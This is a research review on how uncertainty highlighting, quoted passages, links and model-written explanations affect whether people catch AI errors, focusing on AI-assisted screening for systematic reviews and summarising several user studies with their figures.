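Both colour schemes made a significant difference, and neither significantly changed people's ratings of the tool. People who saw the colours were also selective about which answers they questioned. Among those who began by asking for a full comparison of the cars, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second decision, when the answer was usually right, compared with 15 of 31 on the third. This is better evidence of selective questioning than most warnings have produced.

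But the experiment tested the warning under ideal conditions. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first query in the third decision. Red therefore tended to appear when the number was wrong, and asking again produced the right one. The colours also marked the few numbers that determined the choice. Even so, more than 40 per cent of people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

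### Marking uncertain text in longer answers

Later studies with more ordinary signals have been less encouraging. In *To rely or not to rely?*, colouring improbable words made people reject more wrong advice on logic questions but did not clearly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that colouring the less probable words in an AI's answer can even increase agreement with the AI. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words, darker for less probable ones.

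People with shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for people without any uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading seems to have made people more lenient. The two groups' accuracy hardly differed, at 64.8 and 65.7 per cent. The other two displays did not increase agreement or improve accuracy. Showing scores for each step led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because seeing the scores felt like checking the answer.

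Surprisingly, the warning made people more likely to agree, possibly because they treated unshaded words as confirmed. If the model gives a false statement a high probability, the statement appears unshaded among a few harmless words in red. Villavicencio and colleagues did not choose answers based on how good their uncertainty scores were, and they note that models are often overconfident when wrong. Their displays also differed in design and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between groups.

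A model's word probabilities don't always show where its text is wrong. It may split probability between "large" and "big" when either would do, or give a high probability to a common mistake. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that uncertainty about words did not always match correctness, particularly when the model was working from material in its prompt. Triage tools use models this way, giving them a paper to answer from. Highlights might be more useful if they marked text that a person is likely to need to change. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of AI-written code by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlights based on the chance that a programmer would edit the code worked better than highlights based on the model's probabilities.

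Even a good signal may not change much by itself. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several indicators of confidence or sources in a chatbot's answers. Some raised people's initial trust slightly, but trust and perceived accuracy often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between indicators disappeared.

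A warning may do more if it also helps the reader decide what to do next. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) groups uncertain text into passages, ranks them by priority, and gives each one background for judging it and a choice of responses. In a study of 18 people who used both this system and plain confidence marks, the system made checking more efficient and less work. The sample is small, and the study did not test unmarked text, so it cannot show whether either kind of marking is better than none. But the result fits the car experiment, where red numbers helped because people could ask again and get a better answer. In screening, a red "12 participants" would similarly be most useful next to a link to the sentence in the paper that gives the number.

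## Whether citations, passages and explanations help readers catch errors

A link to the supporting sentence helps readers catch errors only if they follow it, which takes time that people triaging documents are trying to save. Their chance of catching an error therefore depends partly on how easily the interface lets them check the source.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an unavoidable habit of mind. People weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task themselves, against the benefit of getting the answer right. If neither seems worth the effort, they accept what the AI gives them. They may do all this without being aware of it. In a simplified version for a single answer, a person checks when

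q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from leaving the error in place, and c is the effort of checking. The reader estimates all four, and wrong estimates can lead them to skip a worthwhile check or make a useless one.

In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On an easy maze, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance, which matches most earlier studies. Explanations did reduce it on harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort than following the explanation. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when right answers earned more money. The researchers suspect that many earlier experiments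 found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

To illustrate the account's prediction for a reading tool with invented numbers, suppose the tool reports how many participants each study had, 5 per cent of its numbers are wrong, and each undetected error adds ten minutes to the reviewer's later work. A check that catches every error then saves an average of 30 seconds of that work per paper.

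| What the tool offers | Time to check | Errors revealed | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the full paper | 45 seconds | All | 30 seconds |
| Quoted passage | 15 seconds | 80% | 24 seconds |
| Generated explanation | 10 seconds | 20% | 6 seconds |

Of citations, passages and explanations, only passages save the reader more time than they take. Explanations are the quickest to read, but they are more text from a model, and the reader would have to open the paper to find out whether they are true. A reader who overestimates how many errors an explanation reveals will still read it and feel that they have checked the answer. Having to open the paper is an important difference from the mazes, where people could test the explanation against the maze in front of them.

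If only 1 per cent of the numbers were wrong, each check would save a fifth as much time, and no check would be worthwhile. People therefore have good reason to check a more accurate model's output less. In a systematic review, though, patients and doctors may bear most of the loss from an error, so a reviewer who considers only their own time will check too little.

### Full article, passages or explanation

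In an experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles. They recruited 162 US adults online and assigned 54 to each kind. Participants judged five facts from each of three popular science articles about protecting threatened animals: the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

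GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, extracted the facts. All of its answers turned out to be right, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones as well, and about 30 per cent of the answers that participants saw were wrong. Each group could open one kind of support beside an answer:

- The first group had the full article as a searchable PDF.
- The second had three paragraphs from the article, which a keyword-based search had selected for their similarity to the answer.
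- The third had an explanation that GPT-OSS-20B had written after receiving the article and the answer.

The rates for right and wrong answers in this table were calculated for this report from the published averages, on the assumption that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

| Average per person | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
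| All answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the support (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Passages and explanations both saved time and lowered workload, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people given explanations accepted 59 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 26 per cent for people given the full article. Those given explanations were no less confident in their judgements.

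The three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 (in the order of the table) on the signal-detection measure d′. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, although d′ is imprecise when people accept nearly every right answer. Passages made people stricter, but the effect was weaker.

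Leniency does less harm when the tool is more accurate. This table applies the same rates to 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. People might well behave differently if errors were this rare.

| Per 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 13 | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 87 | 151 | 18 |

People with explanations would now be the most accurate, at about 95 per cent, but they could get the same score by accepting every answer without reading it. In screening, accepting a wrong answer can put a false number in the review, while rejecting a right one usually means a second look at the paper, so the passages and the full article still look better than explanations.

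The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that produced the answers, but people trusted the explanations themselves no more than other groups trusted the article or passages. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more tended to accept more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Irons and colleagues suggest that trust and acceptance may each increase the other. Someone who has accepted nearly every answer may conclude that the AI is accurate, then check later answers less carefully.

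### Simple facts and longer answers

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues compared simple answers, such as the location, with longer ones that combined several points, such as the recommended actions. The kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers. On longer answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

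One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and a single sentence mentioning Scotland is enough to refute it. Another listed feeding stations, limits on hunting permits and a public education campaign as the recommended actions. To reject that list, a reader must know that the article does not recommend some of those actions anywhere, which three paragraphs cannot show. People with passages accepted fewer of the longer answers than people with the full article did. Irons and colleagues speculate that people with passages rejected answers that the passages neither confirmed nor refuted.

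People with explanations, by contrast, accepted more of the longer answers than either of the other groups. This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most on harder tasks. The comparisons differed, though, because everyone in Irons and colleagues' experiment had some kind of support. The results are also compatible if an explanation helps only when it makes checking easier. A long answer about an article takes more work to verify, and a model-written explanation does little to reduce that work.

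Irons and colleagues left out a participant's answers on any article for which that person had barely used the support, so the experiment shows what happens once people open the support but not whether they would open it. The participants also had no stake in the results, and professional reviewers might be more critical of the explanations.

### What a different prompt might change

The researchers instructed GPT-OSS-20B to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain "why it thinks the answer is correct or not". Participants therefore had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent second opinion, but it was usually the same model's justification of an answer it had been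 given.

A neutral prompt asking the model whether the article supports the answer would probably have exposed many more of the errors. Zyskind found that models rejected most of their own wrong descriptions of papers when asked to check them separately. People who tend to follow explanations would then have rejected more wrong answers, but an earlier experiment with a neutral prompt shows that they could still be misled whenever the model was mistaken.

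Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given ten Wikipedia passages and asked whether the claim was true, was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

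| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages and the AI's explanation | 87% | 43% |

(The columns refer to the verdict in the ordinary explanation, including for groups that did not see it.)

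People judged claims with 74 per cent accuracy when they saw explanations and 73 per cent when they saw passages, but they took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Anyone who adopted the AI's verdict every time would have scored 78 per cent, higher than people who read the explanations and judged for themselves.

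The passages were a demanding alternative. They averaged 188 words each, so reading all ten in two and a half minutes would mean reading about 750 words a minute. People must have skimmed them. For nearly a fifth of the claims, the ten passages also lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict. A tool that quotes two sentences would be much quicker to use, provided it picks the relevant ones.

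### Two attempts at a remedy

Si and colleagues first had the model argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. People who saw both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the ordinary explanation when that explanation was wrong (56 per cent compared with 35), but significantly less accurate when it was right (73 compared with 87). Weighted by how often the explanation was right, the accuracy of people who saw both arguments was about 69 per cent, so two-sided arguments did not improve judgements overall.

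GPT-3.5 could write convincing arguments for false claims. One claim correctly stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre had 2,326 wins but ranked him third in history instead of fifth, and the model's argument for it repeated the wrong ranking. Sometimes, though, the model gave the same answer twice when assigned opposite sides, and people used this as a clue. Newer models would probably write more convincing arguments for either side, which would remove the clue.

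A prompt that asks only for faults in an answer would probably make people stricter about right and wrong answers alike, as the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* did. A critical explanation could be more useful if it had to quote the sentence in the paper that contradicts the answer. That would be harder for a model to do when the answer is right, and the reader could check the quotation quickly.

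The other remedy was to show the passages together with the ordinary explanation. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for explanations alone and 54 per cent for passages alone. Neither difference was significant, with 16 people per group. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation didn't save them reading time. Adding an explanation to the passages gave no clear benefit and may have distracted people from them.

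### Links to sources

Most chat assistants link to whole web pages instead of passages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such links in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the links led to real, relevant pages.

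The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. This explains why the people in the table who had no links accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes their d′ negative. The d′ values are calculated here from the published rates.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
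| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| d′ | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, an effect few aids in other experiments have had. The improvement was modest, and people with links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

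Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and participants opened at least one for only 26 per cent of the answers that had them. When they did, they spent about a minute longer on the question. On questions that Theta got wrong, people were right 37 per cent of the time if they had opened a link and 24 per cent if they had not. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests.

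Even after opening a relevant page, people agreed with Theta on 63 per cent of its wrong answers. Readers who follow a link still have to find the fact on the page and sometimes do a calculation. In terms of the cost-benefit account, links take a lot of effort to use and are less likely to reveal an error than one might expect. Linking to a particular sentence would help with both problems.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer with no explanation or links, people wrote a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time. This fell to 47 per cent with links and 28 per cent with an explanation. They could not get a reply from Theta, so the experiment doesn't show whether their questions would have exposed the errors. But an explanation seems to leave people feeling they have nothing more to ask, even when the answer is wrong.

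### Contradictions as a warning

In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions and there were only three, so other features of those questions could explain some of the difference.

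Self-contradiction was also the most common clue for Si and colleagues' participants. When people with only an explanation correctly overruled it, they cited a contradiction in about 41 per cent of cases. Noticing a contradiction takes little effort because all the evidence is on the screen, though most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment missed or ignored it.

Kim and colleagues suggest having software find and highlight contradictions. This would help with a summary that reports 40 participants in one sentence and 14 in another. But as models become more coherent, fewer of their errors will produce contradictions, and readers will depend more on comparing the output with the source.

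### Citations as decoration

People can also treat a citation as a sign of quality without opening it. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that an answer was more credible simply because it had links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 online participants each ask GPT-4 ten questions on any topic. It answered in up to three sentences, and each person saw either no citations, one citation or five. Some of the people who saw citations were given random links from other participants' questions.

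People trusted answers significantly more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The result for zero, one and five citations is less certain than it appears because the analysis treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them.

Ding and colleagues chose the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched GPT-4's finished answer and attaching the top results, so even these pages were not the source of the answer. A page found this way can be on the right subject without supporting the answer, as can also happen with the evidence paragraphs in Qlarify.

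Participants checked a citation on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10 per cent. They gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues expected this because they regard trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. The correlation does not show whether people checked because they already had doubts or whether a random link gave them doubts.

Ding and colleagues measured trust but not reliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted about 76 per cent of wrong answers when they had links but did not open them, and about 80 per cent when there were no links. People chose whether to open the links, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that unopened links led to more mistakes. The links did make people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. Broken or irrelevant links would give people this reassurance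 with little or no chance of finding the error, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links could do harm.

### How often people open the evidence

Logs from Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, let researchers study this outside the laboratory. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,935 queries that users had agreed to share between February and August 2025. Asta has one tool that finds papers and another that answers questions with a report. A citation in the report opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper and a link to its page.

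The following rates are not strictly comparable because the studies counted different actions. Following a link to a paper's page in Asta takes more effort than viewing an excerpt.

| Study | Action | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud with a researcher | Checking a source when ChatGPT gave any | 64% of tasks |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening a link | 26% of answers |
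| Fok and colleagues, Qlarify on a public website | Opening the supporting paragraph | 14.8% of expansions |
| Ding and colleagues, online experiment | Checking a citation | 10% of answers |
| Haddad and colleagues, Asta's reports | Opening a cited paper's page | 4 to 6% of reports |

People checked far more often when a researcher was watching, so laboratory studies may greatly overestimate how often they check in practice. The low rate for Asta is still surprising because its users were asking research questions and a single report can cite many papers.

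In the question-answering tool, the rate of clicks on the excerpts rose by 27 per cent in relative terms between a user's first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues think users were discovering that they could verify claims this way, but some of the increase may have come from less interested users leaving after one or two queries.

In the paper-finding tool, clicks on links to papers fell by 24 per cent over the same number of queries. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the list of results, which includes a short generated summary of why each paper is relevant, already gave users enough context. That may be true, but growing complacency would produce the same drop in clicks. The logs don't show whether the summaries were right, or whether anyone who opened an excerpt caught an error.

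Readers may open a paper for reasons other than doubt. Asta's users opened a paper's page from 5.5 per cent of the reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8 per cent of those it rated low quality. They may have wanted to read more about a good answer and may have abandoned a poor one. About half of the people who used the question-answering tool returned to earlier reports, so an unchecked error can mislead the same person more than once.

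### Matching claims to evidence

If people rarely check for themselves, a tool can do more of the comparison for them. PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to break papers and AI answers into separate claims. It then matches the claims in an answer to those in the papers, marks the ones without support, and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. The list of omissions addresses a weakness of links and quoted passages, which can only support or contradict what the answer already contains.

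The system can itself miss claims. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested its extraction step against two existing sets of scientific claims, it recovered 62 per cent of one set and 88 per cent of the other. If it misses a paper's warning about a small sample, that warning will not appear in the list of omissions.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers, who each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. The researchers used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking a sentence in an AI answer brought up the source text.

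| Average per person | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations. Seeing unsupported and missing claims made the participating researchers more sceptical of the AI, but it did not significantly change their confidence or how much they edited the AI's text, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues used as their measure of reliance. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the AI more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57, but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

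Similarity to the draft is a crude measure of reliance, so it does not establish that participants missed the errors. Replacing one false number in a 300-word text hardly changes the score, while rewriting a correct paragraph for style changes it a lot. The study did not count errors in the drafts before and after editing. PaperTrail also marked claims in the answers to participants' questions, not in the draft they were editing. To check a sentence in the draft, a participant had to ask about it, read the marked answer, and then carry any correction back.

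PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer new questions, although answers to prepared questions appeared immediately. Martin-Boyle and colleagues advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and more than half mentioned time as a problem. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict little change in behaviour here, because PaperTrail gave people more reasons to doubt the AI but left checking slow.

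A version for screening could take much less effort to use, because a reviewer deciding whether to include a paper needs to verify only the claims that bear on the inclusion criteria, such as the participants' ages and whether the trial was randomised. The tool could prepare these checks before the reviewer opens the record and put the relevant sentence from the paper beside each claim.

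## Screening decisions with an AI recommendation on display

A recommendation to include or exclude a paper proposes the reader's whole decision, so it matters whether the reader sees it before or after forming a view. Review teams combine people and AI in three main ways:

- The AI ranks the records by likely relevance, and a person works down the list and decides on each one.
- The AI's verdict appears beside each record while the person decides.
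- The person and the AI judge each record separately, and a person settles their disagreements.

| Workflow | What the reader knows of the AI's view before deciding | AI errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| AI ranks, person decides | The record's place in the list | Relevant papers ranked too low for anyone to reach |
| Verdict beside each record | The decision, often with a probability and reasons | Any wrong verdict the reader accepts |
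| Separate judgements | Nothing, until there is a disagreement | Mistakes that the person also makes |

The second workflow gives the AI the most power to anchor the reader, because its answer is on the screen before every decision.

A ranked list is a weaker anchor. Someone who has read 900 of 1,000 records knows that the AI ranked the rest as least likely to be relevant, and may read them less carefully. The greater risk is that nobody reads them. Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026), in *AISysRev*, suggest that teams doing rapid reviews could stop after, say, ten exclusions in a row. If one in ten of the remaining papers were relevant, the next ten would all be irrelevant 35 per cent of the time. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026) used a stricter rule with ASReview, an open-source ranking tool. Before stopping, the screener had to read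 more than 10 per cent of 4,690 records and find 50 irrelevant ones in a row. A run of 50 would occur only 0.5 per cent of the time if one in ten remaining papers were relevant, but 36 per cent of the time if one in fifty were. Anchoring can make early stopping more likely, because a paper wrongly excluded for being low on the list also counts towards the run of exclusions that ends the search.

If the reader and the AI judge each record separately, the reader's first decision stays independent, but a person has to read every record. The AI can still influence whoever settles the disagreements, especially if that person sees its reasons and knows which judgement came from the AI.

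Some teams save more time by having two models judge the records instead of a person and a model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) had two of Meta's Llama models screen 1,888 records. People settled disagreements between the models and checked decisions in which a model reported less than 80 per cent confidence. In a sample of 150 records that people also judged, one model missed 26 of the 80 relevant papers and the other missed 16. Both models may have missed up to 16 of the same papers. They would share about five misses if their mistakes were unrelated, but similar models probably make similar mistakes. A person would see a paper that both models missed only if one of them had reported low confidence.

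People judged 53 per cent of the records in the sample relevant, but only 21 per cent of all 1,888 records went forward to full-text review. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the screening excluded many relevant records.

### What two screening tools show, and when

AISysRev is a web application that runs several language models on titles and abstracts. One of its two main views lists papers by the models' average probability of inclusion, for teams that want to read only the most promising ones. The other shows a single paper with each model's include-or-exclude decision, a score from 1 to 7, and a probability. Huotala and colleagues intend this view for reviews in which people will read every paper anyway.

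A reviewer who runs three models sees nine indicators for one decision. Three matching recommendations may look like independent confirmation, even if all the models made the same error in interpreting a term. But the results appear only after someone runs the models, so a team can avoid anchoring by screening the papers first.

*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for screening titles and abstracts. If a team has already run a model on the records, reviewers see its probability of inclusion beside each one, and the passages it gave as evidence are highlighted. A "Blind" setting hides reviewers' decisions from one another but does not hide the model's. Two reviewers who are supposed to work independently can therefore both start from the same AI recommendation, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the decision is right.

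When reviewers read full papers, the extension by default highlights the passages the model used, all in the same colour, and hides the model's verdict. Teams can turn off the Blind setting to see the verdict, or hide the passages as well. Kataoka and colleagues treated the visibility of the model's judgement as "a blinding problem". The same reasoning applies to titles and abstracts, where reviewers have less text to check the verdict against.

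The neutral display probably reduces the influence of the model's recommendation on the reviewer but doesn't remove it. The model selects two to five passages, and if it recommends excluding a paper, most of those passages may support exclusion. A reviewer who reads little else could then reach the same verdict without seeing the recommendation.

### The errors a reader would need to catch

In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) used AISysRev to screen 1,044 papers from six software-engineering reviews and compared the results with human decisions to study where models go wrong. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on every review and added Claude Haiku 4.5 on one. They then sorted the disagreements by cause. The totals here are summed from the results for each review and exclude five cases that the researchers attributed to human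 error.

| Cause of the disagreement | Model excluded a relevant paper | Model included an irrelevant paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the wrong topic or misapplied a criterion | 14 | 22 |
| Misjudged a paper that only touched on the topic | 5 | 18 |
| Read a key term too narrowly or too broadly | 12 | 7 |
| Lacked information that the abstract left out | 10 | 3 |
| Gave a keyword too much weight | 0 | 8 |
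| Combined the criteria wrongly | 4 | 0 |

Someone who reads the abstract can easily spot many of the wrong inclusions. One model, screening for a review about women who contribute to open-source projects, included a study of people with diabetes because they used open-source software to deliver insulin. Models also confused testing AI with using AI to test other software. If a reader accepts a wrong inclusion like these, someone will probably correct it when they read the full paper.

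The wrong exclusions are harder to catch. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not classify the company as part of the software industry. Both models excluded a paper on hackathons whose abstract mentioned time pressure only in a vague sentence about the findings. The human reviewers kept it because they knew such a sentence probably meant the paper contained evidence. A reader who sees "exclude" beside an abstract like this has little evidence against it, so anchoring is likely to be strongest where the model needs correcting.

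Gemini repeatedly gave a correct rationale but the opposite decision when applying a criterion that contained "not". A reviewer could notice this error by reading the rationale, but not from the decision or probability alone. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend having the model judge each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary software. This would also let a reviewer see which criterion had caused an exclusion.

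The models also helped in some cases. Both human reviewers had overlooked a study mainly about time pressure in a software team, and they changed their decision after seeing the models' reasons. Because the reviewers had decided before seeing those reasons, the models could expose the mistake without having influenced the original judgement.

Huotala and colleagues' trial of AISysRev on 137 of these papers suggests that AI recommendations can do little to help or harm most screening decisions. They classed 113 papers as easy and 24 as borderline, and the models were reliable on the easy ones. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when performance is poor on the papers where reviewers most want advice.

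The study's agreement figures may be unreliable. They use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Mäntylä and colleagues report a kappa of 0.709 for a review of AI in education, but people included 8 of 100 papers and the models included 23. With those counts, kappa can be at most about 0.45. The study's examples of errors do not depend on this calculation.

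### The model's accuracy and the reader's accuracy

When a person sees a model's verdicts, their accuracy depends on which verdicts they accept. Testing the model does not measure this, so the model's accuracy alone does not predict the person's.

*Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* (2025) tested Review Copilot, a screening program built on GPT-4, against the decisions in four published reviews. On titles and abstracts, the program correctly included 99.2 per cent of relevant records and correctly excluded 83.6 per cent of irrelevant ones. At those rates, if a reviewer used it on 1,000 records, of which 20 were relevant, it would recommend including nearly all of the 20, along with about 161 irrelevant ones. Almost nine in ten of its "include" recommendations would be wrong, so a careful reviewer would get used to overruling them. A reviewer who also overruled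 two of the correct ones would find only 90 per cent of the relevant papers, despite using a program that found 99 per cent.

A reader could also do better than the model, or better than they would alone. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* found an error rate of 10.76 per cent across 329,332 decisions by 85 reviewers. A good second opinion might reduce this rate, provided reviewers do not also adopt the model's mistakes.

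The meaning of a verdict also changes from model to model. Kataoka and colleagues tested eleven models on 1,993 records about animal studies of depression, 280 of them relevant. They told every model to include a record when in doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash missed about 11 relevant records. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash missed about 31, but wrongly included far fewer irrelevant ones. When the threshold for inclusion was set much lower, the newer model found 97.5 per cent of the relevant records. A team that upgrades its model without changing the threshold could therefore see more wrong "exclude" verdicts, even though the screen looks the same.

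Hardly any trials have measured how accurately people make screening decisions in systematic reviews when they can see a model's verdict. Huotala and colleagues leave a comparison of reviewers with and without AISysRev to future work, and Kataoka and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their extension prospectively in a live review. One of the closest studies is Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues' *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (2019). Five professional teams screened the same 2,472 abstracts, and each trained the software on 300 of them. The software temporarily replaced one of the human screeners, so the study tested a way of dividing the work between people and software, not how a verdict affects the person reading it. Evidence on that effect has to come from other kinds of document work.

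### Policy analysts with suggested topics

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two experts listed topics on their own, while the other two worked from GPT-4's list and its labels on the text. The first pair agreed on 27 topics. The pair with suggestions agreed on 12, most of which matched GPT-4's, and mainly grouped or deleted the model's topics instead of adding new ones.

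All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these, including policing and surveillance. Choi and colleagues describe the missed topics as rare, but one of them, civil society advocacy, had a coverage of 16.4 per cent in the first set of interviews.

In the second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, with GPT-4's suggestions for only one of them. Two experts labelled each interview, one with the suggestions and one without.

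| Average | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Words labelled per minute, three experts | 96.4 | 225.0 |
| Agreement with GPT-4 (kappa), four experts | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4's labels that the expert also used | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Expert's labels that GPT-4 also used | 57.7% | 79.5% |

The suggestions increased the experts' speed by 133 per cent, but this result excludes one expert because of interruptions. According to the published figures, that expert was faster without suggestions (250.5 words per minute) than with them (207.7). With all four experts included, the increase falls to about 64 per cent. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few experts.

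The evidence of influence is stronger. Every expert agreed with GPT-4 more when they had suggestions, and this held for every interview. In one interview, kappa was 0.37 for the expert who worked without suggestions and 0.84 for the expert who had them. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored and biased the experts.

Anchoring is the most likely explanation for much of GPT-4's influence on the experts' labels, but the study does not show how much of that influence was harmful. Several topics can fit a paragraph, and an expert may have accepted a suggestion because it was a good one they would otherwise have missed. To separate helpful from harmful influence, other experts would have to judge the final labels without knowing which had come from GPT-4.

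Checking a model against the decisions of people who have seen its output can make it look more accurate than it is. In the same figures, GPT-4 appears much more accurate when compared with experts who had its suggestions, although the same model labelled the same interviews. A screening team that measures accuracy by the share of the model's verdicts its reviewers accept could overestimate it in the same way.

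### Biased recommendations about job applicants

An experiment at the University of Washington measured how a biased AI affects another kind of screening, choosing job applicants to interview. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The applicants being compared were men with similarly strong work histories. Their names and the organisations they belonged to suggested that they were white or, depending on the participant's group, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

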